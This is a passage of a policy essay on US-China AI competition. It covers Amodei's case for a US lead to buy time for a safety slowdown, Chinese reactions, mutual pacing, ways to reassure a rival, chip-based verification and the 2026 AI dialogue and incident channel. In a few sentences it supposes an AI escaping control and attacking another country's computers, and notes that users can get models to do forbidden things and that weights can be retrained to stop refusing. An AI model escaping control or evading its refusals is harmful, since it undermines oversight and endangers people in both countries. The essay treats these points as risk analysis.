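Amodei's supporters could reply that his figures imply a target. If developers need a year or two for safety work, a lead of that length is enough, and the United States should not seek a longer one. This is a good answer if someone commits to the target in advance. Otherwise, an official who has reached a lead of 12 months can point to the next Chinese model and ask for 18.

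A government could also decide when to slow down based on the danger instead of the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Their threshold wouldn't change every time a Chinese company released a good model. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they also want a longer lead over China, to gain time and leverage in negotiations.

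### Would Washington use the time?

A longer lead lets a country be more careful but doesn't guarantee that it will be. In Armstrong and his colleagues' race model, the leader uses its lead to take precautions because it wants to survive and expects to win anyway. American officials have given little sign that they would do the same. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States couldn't have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent thought companies should answer for what they build but stressed staying ahead.

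All three want the lead that Amodei argues for, but not the slowdown he wants it for. If Congress tightened the chip controls because of his essay and passed no limits on American companies, the United States would have a longer lead and the race would continue at full speed. Amodei can answer that companies can do some of the work without the government, since Anthropic has already promised access to evaluators. But he also writes that some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support.

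Supporters of a longer lead could avoid this problem with a law that both tightened export controls and obliged American developers to slow down once they crossed a danger threshold. Such a law would also give China some evidence that the controls were for safety.

### How the plan looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators read the essay as a plan to contain their country. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports. A China Daily commentary compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

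Other Chinese experts doubted that anyone would slow down. In the Global Times report *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua says American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". On this view, Amodei and the officials who reject a slowdown both want to preserve American dominance and disagree only about how. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, also from Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business.

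The critics are right about the measures against China. Amodei says he expects these measures to slow China's progress, which is stalling by any ordinary definition. The critics are less convincing about the rest of the essay, because giving outsiders access to Anthropic's training processes does nothing to hold China back. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false, and China's standards agency and internet regulator have both acknowledged that AI may escape human control.

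Beijing has its own version of Amodei's fear. Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political system and critical infrastructure. Amodei's rule is that a country should slow down only by as much as it leads. China is behind, so if it adopted this rule, it couldn't slow down until it had overtaken the United States. If both countries followed the rule, only the leader would ever slow down, and only until the other caught up. Two countries that want to slow down together therefore need a different rule.

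### The case for slowing down together

If both countries agreed to move at half pace, the United States would keep its six-month lead and neither would need to hinder the other. That is the same lead it would have if it slowed down and halved China's pace by force, but without the retaliation. Both would also have more time to make their AI safe, which matters because an accident in either country could harm both.

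If both countries slow down equally, China stays in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China won't accept that permanently. He argues that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal.

Used in this way, stalling is a bargaining tool. The threat has to come with a believable promise to lift the restrictions if China agrees, because otherwise China gains nothing by agreeing. American policy doesn't work like this at present, since Bessent has said that the chip restrictions will stay. A threat might also fail if, as Salib himself suggests, China refuses to be second for ever. It may then refuse even under pressure, and the United States would have to offer something, such as chips or a gradually shrinking lead.

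Salib's and Amodei's plans both assume that the United States will stay ahead for some time. They also require China to believe that the United States would not use that lead to crush it.

### How a leader could reassure its rival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could show that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They call such use "trampling". They define restraint as limits on how a country uses its AI, so a country could show restraint without slowing its AI development. They recommend showing restraint for the United States' own benefit, because a rival that fears trampling may start a preventive war.

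A country's promise is hard to believe because, if it gained overwhelming power, it would no longer face the pressures that make it keep its word today. Its intentions might also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones.

Patell and Guest show that many of the sacrifices a state might make to back up a promise don't make it convincing. Suppose Washington gave up an expensive weapons programme as a sign of good faith. A peaceful government would do this to avoid being attacked. A government that planned to dominate China would do it too, since it would have even more to gain from not being attacked before its AI was ready. China therefore couldn't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faced.

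A penalty works better if it falls only on a government that breaks its promise. Damage to its reputation is one such penalty, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, and foreign governments would have little power left to do so. The United States could put assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its promise. If trampling were worth 100 to an aggressive government and the loss of reputation offset 10 of that, the escrow would have to hold more than 90. Putting up enough may be impossible if AI makes the country so rich that today's assets are small by comparison.

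The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it. Developers already write documents that set out how their models should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty. Such a rule would be a useful signal, but not a guarantee. Users can still get models to do forbidden things, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to stop refusing. Harmless-looking research might produce a weapon that works without AI. A guarantee would also have to cover each model's successors, and a method that fixed an AI's behaviour across generations of models would make mistakes very hard to correct.

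Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the world as it is, because China can't be sure that it is in danger. With that uncertainty, even imperfect measures can be enough to prevent a war. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to get one, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The chance of all three is 10%. If China would attack at anything above 8%, measures that cut the 40% to 20% would lower the total to 5% and prevent a war.

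If a longer lead raises the second figure in the same example from 50% to 90%, the danger China sees rises to 18%. The same reassurance then reduces it only to 9%, which is still too high. A country that lengthens its lead therefore has to do more to reassure its rival, and the measures that lengthen the lead make its promises harder to believe.

### What inspectors could check

Patell and Guest note that a rival would want proof that the American AI systems it knows about are safe for it, and that there are no others. An agreement to slow down needs similar checks on both sides. Chips and data centres are the best place to start, since only a few factories make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

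A count of chips could show roughly how much computing power a country has. Sales records would show how many chips entered the country, and inspectors could compare serial numbers on site. Satellites would help find undeclared sites. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a hidden site with 100,000 of them would need around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site with 10,000 would need only 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre or factory. Under the assumptions used for the November chip rule, the smaller site could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. Inspections could therefore catch a secret project on the scale of today's frontier much more easily than a small one, though small projects will become more dangerous as software improves.

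Counting chips can't show what the chips are being used for or how good the algorithms are, so someone has to inspect the work inside AI companies. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators could see a company's training processes as well as its finished models. But each government would worry that the other's evaluators were stealing its methods, and might not trust evaluators the other had chosen to inspect its own companies.

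Tools that would let countries check on each other without revealing secrets are still at an early stage. Fist and colleagues want the government to speed up their development so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. Patell and Guest mention hardware that would restrict what chips can be used for, but this hardware may need several years of work.

American export controls make an agreement harder to check in some ways and easier in others. They have pushed part of China's chip supply into smuggling. Nobody, perhaps not even Beijing, knows how many chips smugglers have brought in, so no count based on sales records could now be accurate. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American companies can't count. But smuggling has led Congress and Nvidia to take up tracking, and software that locates chips would also help with checking an agreement.

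### Preparing for a rival that gets ahead

In a RAND strategy called AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller reject the choice between winning the AI race and slowing it. They think it is dangerous to believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should instead concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

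Resilience is attractive mainly because it requires no agreement, no inspections and no exact estimate of the lead. It also allows a country to slow down for longer. If the United States had a six-month lead and were well enough protected to tolerate being three months behind China for a while, it could delay by nine months instead of six. Every improvement in its defences would allow more delay, just as a longer lead would, without China having to lose anything.

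However, the strategy doesn't limit the pace of AI, so by itself it does little to address the fear that made Amodei call for a slowdown. Defences against Chinese weapons won't help much if an American company loses control of its own AI. Resilience is best seen as a way to make a slowdown less risky, and it would be useful even without one. China could follow the same strategy, though each side might mistake some of the other's preparations for plans to attack.

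### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in 2024. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to directly discuss slowing down. It also suggested more modest topics, such as sharing research and finding a common way to define urgent safety concerns.

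The outcome was closer to the modest topics, and neither government announced any limit on the pace of development. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both governments had agreed on that name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may only reflect Trump's fondness for the phrase. It could also matter, because a dialogue on superintelligence suggests talks about the most dangerous future systems, while a dialogue on AI could cover anything, including China's complaints about chips.

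The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they reached their understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. It isn't clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue by then.

The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue achieves little. If an AI system escapes and attacks computers in the other country, that country's government may think its rival ordered the attack. A quick and honest message could prevent retaliation for an accident. The channel could also help a government that suspected sabotage after a failed training run. But each government will wonder whether the other is using the channel to excuse a deliberate attack, so the channel will work better if the two have already exchanged technical evidence about smaller incidents.

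### Why chip controls and talks go on together

Washington issued its rule on rented computing power three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Such controls are compatible with the talks because they are meant to keep the United States ahead, while the talks concern accidents and misunderstandings that could hurt both countries. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow similarly set up a hotline while they continued to build missiles against each other.

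Both governments also have other interests at stake. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that leaders have to consider AI alongside everything from the war in Iran to rare earths. Trump wants minerals and a trade deal as well as a lead in AI. Xi wants relief from the controls, and talking to Trump may be his best chance of getting it. Because the talks also require so little of either leader, neither has much reason to cancel them.

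Some Americans argue that the controls strengthen the talks. Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to give the United States leverage, and Anthropic believes it would help efforts to engage with Chinese experts on safety. The first claim is plausible, since Beijing might offer more for chips it can't make. But leverage works only if Washington is willing to trade the controls, and officials who want to stay ahead whatever China does wouldn't make that trade. Anthropic's claim is harder to accept, because Chinese experts have so far treated calls for a longer lead as evidence of bad faith. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also questions the assumption that the contest will be decided within a couple of years. If the contest lasts much longer, the United States will need China's cooperation after losing much of its leverage.

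The controls have not stopped the talks so far. China protested against the November rule, but Xi still met Trump. A channel for incidents can probably survive this kind of rivalry, because it requires little of either government and neither has to trust the other's long-term plans. An agreement to slow down would require much more of China. China would have to leave the United States ahead, open its data centres to some kind of inspection, and believe that the United States was not restricting its chips to keep it behind for good.

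The talks could also weaken the controls. In 2025 Washington suspended its ownership rule as part of a trade truce, and China may hope for similar concessions in return for cooperation on safety. Americans who value the controls therefore have a reason to distrust the dialogue. Keeping the incident channel separate from trade could reassure them, since neither government could then threaten to stop reporting accidents to win a concession on chips. An agreement on the pace of AI probably couldn't be kept separate from trade, because a limit on computing power would have to settle how many chips each country may have.
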